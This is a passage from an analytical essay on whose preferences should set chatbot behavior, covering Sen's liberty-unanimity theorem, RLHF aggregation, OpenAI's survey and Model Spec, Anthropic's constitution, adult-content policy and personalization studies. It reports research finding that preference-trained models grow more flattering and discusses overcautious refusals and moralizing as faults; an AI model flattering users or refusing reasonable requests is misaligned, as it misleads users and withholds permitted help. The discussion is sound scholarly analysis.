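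Harsanyi would also replace the remaining preferences with the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. If the mother wants the chatbot to avoid politics with her son because she overestimates how easily it could sway him, Harsanyi would count what she would want if she judged its influence accurately.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff drew a related distinction between what people want as consumers and what they judge to be right as citizens. He asked his students about a ski resort that Disney had planned beside Sequoia National Park. Many would have enjoyed skiing there, but almost all opposed building the resort. Sagoff thought they were making a claim about how their country should treat the land. He thought an economist would misunderstand that claim by treating it as a taste for wilderness and subtracting it from the value of the skiing.

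*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies a similar distinction to training, separating people's welfare from their "all-things-considered preferences", which take social and moral considerations into account. Adding up everyone's answers with equal weight may be reasonable if the developer wants to know what would benefit people immediately, but it is less appropriate for judgments about what is good overall. As with the raters who chose between a story and a refusal, the developer may not know which kind of answer it has collected.

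On these views, a developer should assess a societal judgment by the reasons behind it. Suppose 900 survey respondents oppose explicit stories because they expect lonely readers to become attached to the chatbot. If that doesn't happen, all 900 are wrong, and another 900 who agreed would be wrong too. But if 50 therapists each report seeing such attachments, each report adds evidence, because the therapists have seen different patients.

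Assessing people's reasons works better for factual claims than for moral ones. No experiment can show whether explicit stories are degrading, and the people assessing the reasons would work for a company that profits from the product. When reasonable people disagree about a rule that has to be the same for everyone, a vote at least gives each of them a say. The case for a vote is weaker when each adult can have a different setting, because nobody has to accept anyone else's choice.

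Dworkin didn't expect governments to sort voters' personal preferences from their external ones, because a ballot doesn't show why someone cast it. Instead, he proposed protecting certain freedoms, such as free expression and choice in sexual relationships, from the majority. Similarly, a developer could guarantee adults control over some of their own settings instead of trying to filter external preferences out of its surveys. But the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small guarantee of this kind can conflict with what everybody wants.

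### Sen's prude and lewd reader

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that take everybody's ranking of the possible outcomes and produce a ranking for society. He asked for three things, which Geist (2009) sets out exactly in slides on the paper:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any rankings people might have.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does society. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
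- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each control at least one pair of outcomes. Whichever of the pair that person prefers, society prefers too.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always leave at least one outcome that no other outcome beats.

His example involves two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The first, a prude, would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The second, a lewd reader, would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

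| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Give each man control over his own reading, and add unanimity:

1. If the lewd reader doesn't have the book, the only question is whether the prude reads it. The prude would rather not, so "no one reads" beats "prude reads".
2. If the prude doesn't have it, the only question is whether the lewd reader reads it. He would like to, so "lewd reads" beats "no one reads".
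3. Both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads", so by unanimity "prude reads" beats "lewd reads".

Together these give

prude reads > lewd reads > no one reads > prude reads

The ranking is circular, so any choice society makes either overrides one man's decision about what he reads or leaves both men with an outcome they like less than another available one.

The full proof has to cover any two pairs of outcomes that the two people might control. If they control the same pair, the rule fails as soon as they disagree about it. If their pairs share one outcome, as in the story of the book, rankings like the prude's and the lewd reader's produce a circle. The remaining case has four different outcomes. Suppose the first person controls the choice between *x* and *y*, and the second controls the choice between *z* and *w*. Geist gives them these rankings:

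First person: *w* > *x* > *y* > *z*

Second person: *y* > *z* > *w* > *x*

The first person's control puts *x* above *y*, and the second person's puts *z* above *w*. Both people prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*. So *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, *z* beats *w*, and *w* beats *x*.

### Two chatbot users

Unlike two readers with one book, two chatbot users can both have explicit stories at once, so there are four outcomes instead of three. Their preferences also don't have to be as odd as those of Sen's characters. Suppose Ana and Ben both like explicit stories but think other people shouldn't have them. Each values having the stories at 1 and the other person not having them at 2.

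| | Ben has stories | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana has stories** | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 0 |
| **Ana doesn't** | Ana 0, Ben 3 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

If each of them controls their own setting, both turn the stories on, because that adds 1 to their own score whatever the other does. They end up at 1 each, when they could have had 2 each with both settings off. The circle from Sen's example also appears:

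1. Ana controls her own setting, so "both have stories" beats "only Ben has them".
2. Ben controls his, so "only Ben has them" beats "neither has them".
3. Both prefer having none to both having them, so "neither has them" beats "both have stories".

The remaining outcome, in which only Ana has stories, loses to "both have stories" because Ben would turn his on.

This has the same structure as the social dilemma in which 11 people used AI assistants that favored their users. In that dilemma, a rule that bound everybody made everyone better off. But an assistant that wins its user a job takes that job from another applicant, whatever that applicant thinks of assistants, while Ben's stories affect Ana only in that she disapproves of them. If the developer follows Dworkin and deletes the 2s from the table, the best outcome is for both Ana and Ben to have stories, and there is no longer a dilemma.

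For the conflict to arise, Ana and Ben must also each care more about restricting the other person than about their own access. If having the stories were worth 3 to each of them instead of 1, they would each score 3 with both settings on and 2 with both off, so neither would want a ban.

### Ways out

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. Ana could give up her stories if Ben gives up his. Both would prefer the result, and each would have used their control over their own setting to get it.

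Sen's framework leaves out how an outcome comes about, but much depends on it. In one outcome described in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, the prude "is forced to read the book". In a discussion quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men agree that he will read it. Sen's ranking treats these as the same outcome, but someone who cares about liberty could easily object to the forced reading and accept the agreed one.

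Chang answers several objections that Sen raised to Gibbard's solution. Sen complained that whenever personal rights conflict with unanimity, the rights give way. Chang replies that this happens only when the people who hold the rights care more about something else. Sen also doubted that the lewd reader could make sure the prude really read the book, which Chang considers a practical problem, not a reason to think the deal undesirable. Finally, Sen suggested that someone might refuse such a deal on principle even if it would make him happier. Chang answers that such a person prefers, all things considered, not to make the deal, so the two people no longer agree and the unanimity requirement doesn't apply.

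Chatbots make the practical problem easier in that a developer could lock both accounts until Ana and Ben agree to unlock them. But they also make it much harder, because a waiver binds only people who agree to it. Suppose each user has a 99 percent chance of accepting a mutual ban, independently of everyone else. The chance that everyone in a group of 1,000 would accept is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A developer with hundreds of millions of users will practically never have unanimous consent, and a survey in which most people favor a restriction doesn't show that the rest have waived anything.

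Sen thought that even a unanimous preference shouldn't always decide the matter, since it may rest on a wish to interfere in somebody else's life. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, went further and would always put rights first. People would exercise their rights, and society would then choose among the remaining options. Under this rule, each adult would control their own chatbot setting for explicit stories, and other people's opinions could affect only the remaining choices, such as whether the setting starts on or off.

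Limiting unanimity requires judging people's motives, which Geist notes can be unclear. The prude may be nosy, or he may worry about how the lewd reader will behave after finishing the book. Ana might worry that Ben will start writing stories about their coworkers. A developer would have good reason to prevent that, but could forbid stories about real people without restricting Ben's other stories.

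Julian Blau, a mathematician, blamed the conflict on what he called meddlesome preferences, in which people care more about someone else's choice than about their own. In the example, Ana and Ben are both meddlesome. If having stories were worth 3 to Ben, he would score 3 with both settings on and 2 with both off. He would no longer agree to a ban, so the conflict would disappear even though Ana was still meddlesome. A developer could respond to two meddlers by ignoring their wishes about each other or by taking away their control over their own settings. The second seems unfair, because they would lose their stories for holding an opinion.

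Others have tried to narrow the liberty itself. Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, argued that there is no general presumption in favor of individual freedom when a choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this version of liberalism is an "empty box". If other people's disapproval counts as an effect on their welfare, a person is free to read a book only when nobody disapproves.

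*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a form of liberty is compatible with a form of unanimity, but the result has the same problem. It gives people control only over choices that don't change how satisfied anyone else is. Ana's control over her stories wouldn't qualify, because Ben cares about them. Her control would qualify if the developer first excluded external preferences when measuring satisfaction, so this solution works for chatbots only with something like Dworkin's rule.

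Someone could also drop the requirement that the rule work for any rankings. If nobody had meddlesome preferences, liberty and unanimity wouldn't conflict in Ana and Ben's case. But Geist finds it hard to justify ruling such cases out, because Sen's example needs only two people and one book. According to a result by the philosopher Hun Chung, summarized in Mapping Ignorance, the conflict remains even when people can describe the same event differently.

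### What the theorem says about training AI

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters replace Sen's readers, and they rank conversations with a model instead of outcomes for a book. Some of their preferences are supposed to be private, such as which stereotypes a user wants the model to avoid. Mishra concludes that a democratic training process can't protect the private preferences of more than one rater, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

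The worked example in the paper doesn't produce a conflict, however. It has three possible answers to a question about a political party:

- Answer 1: the party is fascist.
- Answer 2: the party is not fascist.
- Answer 3: the party is too complicated for either label.

Rater A ranks the answers 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Protecting A's preference puts answer 3 above answer 1, and protecting B's puts answer 2 above answer 3, so the combined ranking is 2, 3, 1. A cycle would require both raters to prefer answer 1 to answer 2, but only A does. Rater B would need the ranking 1, 2, 3, which means wanting the model to call the party fascist (answer 1) and preferring even a denial (answer 2) to a neutral answer (answer 3). But Mishra describes B as strongly opposed to calling the party fascist.

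Sen's theorem doesn't depend on this example, so it still holds for raters. But it proves less than Mishra concludes. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee both liberty and unanimity for every possible set of rankings. The two may not conflict for the rankings people actually have, and the theorem doesn't prove Mishra's further claim that a trained model must fail every user in some way.

Ordinary training isn't designed to give anyone the kind of control Sen had in mind. The preference model learns from all the raters together, and no rater can settle even one comparison alone. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when raters inherently disagree, training a reward model aggregates their preferences as well as estimating a quantity. Sen's theorem then describes what could go wrong if a developer added guarantees of individual control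 to that process.

It is also doubtful that raters should have such control over a model that gives everyone the same answer. Sen's examples of private matters included whether to paint one's own walls pink. A shared model's answers about a political party reach millions of people, so they are not a private matter, and neither A nor B has an obvious right to decide them. A user has a much better claim to decide how a chatbot talks to her when nobody else is in the conversation.

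Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users instead of one model for everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* also favors personalized models, partly on the grounds that there is no principled way to aggregate people's preferences. With personalization, A and B no longer have to get the same answer. But Ana and Ben already had personalized chatbots, and Sen's conflict still arose because each cared about the other's chatbot. Sen's theorem still applies to a developer that gives every user their own settings. That developer has chosen liberty over unanimity, which may well be the right choice.

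How often the two would conflict in practice depends on how many people are as meddlesome as Ana and Ben. OpenAI's survey recorded which answers people preferred for themselves and for the world, but not which preference they cared about more. It would be better to ask people whether they would give up explicit stories themselves if that meant the chatbot would refuse to write them for anyone.

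## How developers set defaults now

For its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked the public how a chatbot should behave and then described what it did with the answers, which companies rarely do. On two subjects, many participants wanted the chatbot to do more than OpenAI was willing to allow for everyone.

### What OpenAI did with its survey

OpenAI had 1,000 people rank answers without asking them to read the whole Model Spec. It then gave the document to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its models at the time, and had the model rank the same answers by how well each one followed it. OpenAI found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time on average.

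If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random rankings would score 50 percent, so 80 percent is well above chance. But some of the agreement may have nothing to do with the Spec. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 Thinking on data related to human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. The model might have ranked many answers as people do even without the Spec. The researchers could check this by having it rank the same answers without the Spec and measuring how much agreement fell.

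The 80 percent figure also concerns personal preferences. Participants had also ranked the answers by what would be best for the world, but OpenAI's account of the comparison mentions only the personal rankings. Agreement with the other rankings could be higher or lower.

Participants and the model agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity. They differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. One of OpenAI's published sample prompts asks for a "steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini" and allows explicit language.

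The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording for the Spec, and kept the wording that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher could pick up things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a chatbot to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure they would have approved.

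OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt. They were less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules, especially rules that users and businesses can't override. The public therefore had the least influence over these fixed limits, even though users who disagree with one have no setting to change.

One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive content as long as it didn't manipulate people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces, allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same condition. It also clarifies that the rule applies equally to every politician, party and campaign.

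LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI set aside two other proposals despite considerable support. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, and the other erotica for consenting adults.

The company objected to tailored political content mainly because of the risk of targeting individual voters on a large scale. It said the study was meant to reveal "individual preferences on specific prompts", and that participants might not have considered wider social effects such as mass political persuasion.

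Survey participants who compare four answers to one request aren't judging what would happen if a campaign made similar requests on a large scale. Suppose a campaign volunteer asks a chatbot for a letter to persuade her neighbor, a retired nurse, by focusing on hospital funding. A participant could reasonably prefer that letter to a generic one. But a campaign could also order 10 million letters, each written around what it knows about the recipient. If each letter raised the chance of winning a vote by 0.1 percentage points, the campaign would gain 10,000 votes, and its opponents would have good reason to do the same.

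Asking participants what was best for the world didn't solve this problem, because they were still comparing answers to a single prompt. A survey could instead ask whether a chatbot should write tailored letters for every campaign that wants them. Some people might oppose that even if they would use the chatbot for one letter.

OpenAI had different reasons for putting off erotica. Participants' support fit the company's earlier intentions, but OpenAI wanted to do more research and build better safeguards first. It also pointed out that participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Children's safety concerns other people, but emotional reliance would mostly affect the adults who had asked for the stories, so that part of the company's caution was closer to paternalism.

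### The user's choices in the Model Spec

OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated October 2026, is organized around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected and following social and professional norms, so it can extend to people who aren't using the chatbot.

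The Spec generally leaves a choice to the user when it mainly affects them. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it and help them think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision.

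People made a similar distinction in the experiment about a stranger's mistaken gamble. They were much more willing to correct the stranger's understanding of the odds than to take the choice away.

The same passage also warns against a model that decides "what future society should choose". OpenAI doesn't want a model to overrule users based on its own view of what is good for them or for society. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one that its models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to obey or ignore instructions based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

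OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and insisting that the user first justify the business ethically would be a violation. Under the Spec, the model shouldn't lecture a person who wants to start a legal tobacco company, even though someone could easily think the world would be better off with fewer of them.

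OpenAI bases the fixed limits on its own judgment of what is too dangerous to allow for anyone, and users can make most of the remaining choices themselves. It says it restricts intellectual freedom only when it believes a rule is necessary for the broad range of businesses and users its models serve. For example, the rule against helping to build a bomb applies even to a user with a harmless reason for asking.

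Those limits also cover harm to the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm "to the user or others". Including harm to the user leaves room for paternalism, and how much depends on what counts as significant harm.

Some defaults also depend on more than what a user would enjoy hearing. The model should be polite but should not flatter the user with white lies that are against her interests. OpenAI also says it does not intend to train its models to keep people chatting when that doesn't benefit them. These rules still use a first-person standard, but it is based on what benefits the user, which may differ from the answer she would rate highest.

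In October 2026, OpenAI began letting users explicitly override its rule about side effects, which covers avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the task. The rule used to have the highest rank, which nobody outside OpenAI can override. The change can affect other people. For example, a user who tells an AI agent to clear out a shared folder quickly may be risking her coworkers' files as well as her own. Other rules about harm still apply. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

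### Judging everyone who might send a request

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. The constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

Anthropic also warns against paternalism. It wants Claude to avoid faults such as moralizing when nobody asked, adding needless warnings, and refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. Claude would therefore usually help an adult plan a difficult solo hike and include any warnings she needs.

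But Claude should also consider people's long-term well-being. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they would endorse this reliance if they thought about it. When a lonely user turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help him find other sources. He can ignore that suggestion and keep talking, which he couldn't do if Claude cut him off at midnight.

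Businesses can restrict Claude's default behavior in their products or expand it within Anthropic's policies, and users can make smaller changes. For example, a user can ask for swearing or harsh feedback, or tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when she talks about personal struggles, provided nothing she says points to a risk. Claude should scrutinize requests to loosen its behavior more than requests to be more careful. A few hard constraints, such as the one against helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people, apply regardless of what anyone asks.

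The clearest societal standard in the constitution is a thought experiment. Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Claude might therefore refuse a very dangerous request even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and might grant a low-risk request even if most senders had bad intentions.

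The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for 1,000 people who send the same message. Each honest sender gains 1 unit from an answer.

| Request | Honest senders | Total gain | Harm per dishonest sender | Total harm | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 999 | 999 | 100 | 100 | Answer |
| How could someone make a deadly virus spread faster? | 999 | 999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Refuse |
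| Write a note explaining why I missed work | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 90 | Answer |

In the virus case, 999 honest people don't get an answer because one stranger would misuse it. Each of the 999 could truthfully tell Claude that answering her would do no harm. She could also agree that Claude should refuse everyone who asks, because she knows it can't tell her apart from the stranger. She can hold both views without overestimating how gullible or careless other people are.

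Context can change how Claude responds by narrowing down who is likely to be asking. Claude can say more about maximum drug doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, although some people will pretend to be one. A pharmacist who knows she can handle the information is more likely to get it through a service built for pharmacies than by vouching for herself in an ordinary chat.

The exercise is about what would happen if Claude answered everyone, not how many people would approve. In this respect it resembles Harsanyi's treatment of ethical preferences. If someone thinks strangers shouldn't read explicit stories, her opinion seems to matter only if it points to some harm the stories would do.

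OpenAI's fixed limits depend on similar reasoning about who might misuse an answer. The main difference is that OpenAI's staff do more of this reasoning when they write the rules, whereas Anthropic leaves more of it to Claude's judgment during the conversation.

### Sexual content for adults

On explicit fiction, OpenAI's written rule, public survey and finished product differed considerably. The February 2025 Model Spec completely prohibited only sexual content involving minors, but it also included the principle against erotica and gore that OpenAI drew on for its survey. Explicit stories about adults were therefore not completely prohibited, but the model generally would not write them on request.

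When OpenAI published the survey in August 2025, it said that allowing erotica needed more work. Less than two months later, Altman promised it to adults who had verified their age. He told critics of the plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He compared the policy to R-rated films, which society restricts for children but lets adults choose for themselves.

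The critics had different reasons. The investor Mark Cuban thought parents wouldn't trust the age checks to keep their children out. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, warned that sexualized chatbots could harm users' mental health. A reliable age check might satisfy Cuban, but it wouldn't address the center's objection, which also applies to adults.

OpenAI made age checks a condition of launching ChatGPT's adult mode. In December 2025, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction system worldwide in January 2026.

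Even an accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and its system classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It would treat 500,000 teenagers as adults and 5 million adults as teenagers. The developer could let fewer teenagers through by classifying more borderline users as minors, but then more adults would have to prove their age. Those adults could do so through an identity check, but some may not want to connect their identity to a request for erotica.

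In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode. Its spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults".

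In *OpenAI’s adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*, Weatherbed instead attributed the delay to internal concerns about moderating the content and protecting children. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, pending research on its effects, including emotional attachment.

All three reasons may have contributed, but they have different implications for adults who want the feature. If the company was busy, those adults could expect to get the feature later. If the company was worried about children, better age checks could bring the feature closer. If it was worried about adults becoming attached to the chatbot, release could depend on research that might take years, and it is unclear what result would be reassuring enough.

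OpenAI went further in separating teenagers from adults. When it added principles for users under 18 to the Spec, OpenAI said they put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals. On August 18, 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens and updated the Spec's guidance on how a model should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The teen version has tighter restrictions on explicit sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

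In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) complains that the company doesn't give these protections to adults. He thinks OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to because the harmful features are profitable. Whether or not he is right about the motive, some adults would probably choose the stricter version for themselves. Treating adults like adults could include letting them turn restrictions on as well as off.

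In September 2026, A Crítica reported that OpenAI was still studying a way to offer adult content. The survey had found support for erotica, and the company's stated principle favored allowing it. But nearly a year after Altman publicly promised it, adults still had no setting to turn on for explicit stories.

### When a model departs from its document

The rules for teenagers show the opposite problem, a product that is less strict than its documents. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the promised guardrails weren't working.

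A parent might approve of every rule OpenAI has written for teenagers and still not want her son to use the product. A survey that covered only the rules would count her as satisfied.

The same caution applies to the 80 percent agreement in OpenAI's survey. Participants agreed with rankings made by a model that was given the Spec to apply, so the figure doesn't show how often they would have approved of ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

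OpenAI separately tests how well its models follow its Model Spec, using a published set of scenarios that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples. Newer models have scored higher, but this is partly because OpenAI judged older models by rules it wrote after training them. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

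When OpenAI released the October 2026 revision, it said that its models did not yet fully reflect the updated document and that it was exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Anthropic likewise acknowledges in its constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude will probably not match the document's description in every respect.

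Outside researchers could measure these gaps for the behaviors most relevant here. They could ask each model for help with a risky but legal hobby, for harsh feedback on a short story and for a political letter aimed at one named voter, repeating each request in many wordings. They could then record how often the model helps, warns or refuses, and compare the results with what its developer has promised. Where users can supposedly adjust the model's behavior, researchers should also check whether it keeps to the new setting twenty messages later.

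## How much weight each judgment should get

OpenAI put off allowing erotica despite support for it in its own survey, partly because participants had not weighed the wider risks. A developer that reasons this way trusts people to know what they want, but not to judge how it would affect everyone. Whether that is reasonable depends on how reliable each kind of judgment is and who is harmed when it is wrong.

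### The case for first-person preferences

Someone who thinks users' own wishes should decide could argue like this:

1. A user knows what she needs from a chatbot better than its developer or other users do.
2. She bears most of the consequences of the answers she gets.
3. Users differ, so any single behavior will suit some of them badly.
4. So a chatbot should treat each user as that user prefers.

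The third premise is hard to dispute. Cristina Gârbacea, in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with careful caveats. Training on their pooled ratings favors directness. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a chatbot that is wrong for her in all three ways.

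The second premise is true of only some requests. A woman who wants longer explanations of tax law bears nearly all the consequences herself, but a landlord who wants help misleading his tenants does not. Cases like the landlord's limit where the argument applies, but they don't refute it.

The first premise is the weakest because developers usually learn what users want from how people rate answers. Raters favor answers that agree with them and judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, according to research cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026). *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated flattering answers 9 percent higher in quality, even though flattery could harm their judgment.

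In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original PRISM survey. Each talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained two of them further on ratings from the original study. Those two were more flattering, by half a point on a 10-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait. Among answers of similar length, each extra point of flattery went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100.

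Participants rewarded specific, tailored answers about twice as much as flattery, so their ratings partly reflected usefulness. The sessions lasted less than an hour on average, too short to show whether the flattery hurt anyone. But a developer that trains a model on such ratings will tend to get more flattery as well as more tailored answers.

People's stated preferences appear steadier. When the participants reread the descriptions of good AI behavior they had written two years earlier, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although many had gone from rarely using AI to using it often. They may have been reluctant to disagree with what they had written. Still, a weaker form of the first premise seems safe: people know what they want from a chatbot when they stop to describe it, and quick ratings record this poorly.

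### The case for societal judgments

The opposite argument starts from the people a user's preference leaves out:

1. A chatbot's answers can affect people other than the user, who have no say in what the user prefers.
2. A default applies to millions of users, so effects too small for any of them to notice can add up.
3. The rules should be fair to users who are less able to protect themselves or to find a setting.
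4. A rule that binds everyone is more legitimate if those people had a say in it.
5. When people judge how a chatbot should behave for everyone, they take these things into account reasonably accurately.
6. So their judgments should decide how it behaves.

There is also a mathematical reason to ask people what they want for everyone. In *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) describe 100 voters choosing between two options. Fifty gain 1 from option A and nothing from option B, while the other fifty gain 100 from B and nothing from A. If everyone votes for what they want for themselves, the vote is tied and A could win, even though B would do 100 times as much good.

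The result changes if voters have some public spirit, which Flanigan and colleagues represent with a number γ between 0 and 1. A voter then values each option at

(1 − γ) × own benefit + γ × average benefit

A supporter of A values A at (1 − γ) + 0.5γ and B at 50γ. She switches to B once γ, the weight she gives to the average benefit, is above about 0.02. More generally, Flanigan and colleagues prove that without public spirit, any non-random voting rule based only on rankings can pick an option worse than the best one by any factor. If every voter has at least a little public spirit, some rules always pick an option within a fixed factor of the best one, however many options there are.

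But the voters in this model know roughly what everyone stands to gain. Flanigan and colleagues show that their guarantees weaken only gradually as voters' estimates become less accurate. Those guarantees only limit how bad the worst result can be, so misjudging what others stand to gain can still reverse a close decision.

That makes the fifth premise the weakest. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested a similar belief against data in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. Across three studies, 1,090 Americans guessed on average that 41 percent of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, while the measured figure was 3.1 percent. In one study, participants were good at recognizing which comments counted as toxic, yet only 8 of 185 avoided overestimating.

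The size of the error depends on the definition of "severely toxic." The 3.1 percent includes only accounts that posted comments nine in ten people would find severely toxic. If the threshold is lowered to half of people, the figure rises to 33 percent, and the average guess is off by only 8 points. Participants in the first study were also nearly right about how much of Reddit's content came from the toxic accounts, guessing 38 percent when the answer was 33. They seem to have noticed how much of this content there was but imagined that far more people were posting it.

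If people make the same mistake about chatbots, they will imagine widespread harm when only a few users are badly hurt. A rule for everybody makes more sense when harm is widespread, but if it falls on a few users, it makes more sense to help those at risk.

### A model for each user or one for everyone

Personalization could settle much of this dispute by having AI behave differently for different people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the potential benefit with an example in which three equally large groups of users value summaries of different lengths as follows.

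| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If everyone must get the same length, short and long summaries tie for the best average. But a common training method would favor medium ones, because it rewards answers for how often they win comparisons, and two of the three groups prefer medium to either alternative. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find the option with the best average from anonymous comparisons, because doing so requires knowing which choices came from the same kind of person. If each group gets its favorite, the average rises to 3, more than twice the average for any single length.

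Gârbacea is right that personalizing behavior such as summary length can help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. She would personalize style, tone, format and level of expertise freely, but value-laden and sensitive topics only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. She would keep factual accuracy, critical safety information and protection from content that harms third parties the same for everyone.

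She considers the objection that billions of chatbots that behave differently would be impossible to audit or hold to a common standard. She replies that fixed bounds on personalization would preserve the standards that matter. That seems right but incomplete, because somebody has to set the bounds, and the middle category covers most of the subjects people disagree about. She suggests a transparent process whose results people can contest, but doesn't say who would make the final decision.

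The measured benefits of personalization are also smaller than the summary example suggests. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants chose the chatbot trained on their own ratings as the best of four 31.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for one trained on everyone's ratings. After a longer conversation, the difference in first choices was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement over an ordinary model came from training on a diverse group of people. Some participants had rated only a few conversations, so a system with years of someone's history might do better.

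Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, had more success with a different method. They had a model use each person's answers to a standard values questionnaire to pick the two values that mattered most for a given request for advice. The advice then matched the person's values better than when the model got their full values profile or only their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. However, a match with someone's values isn't evidence that the advice served them well, since a person who values achievement above everything may most need advice about rest.

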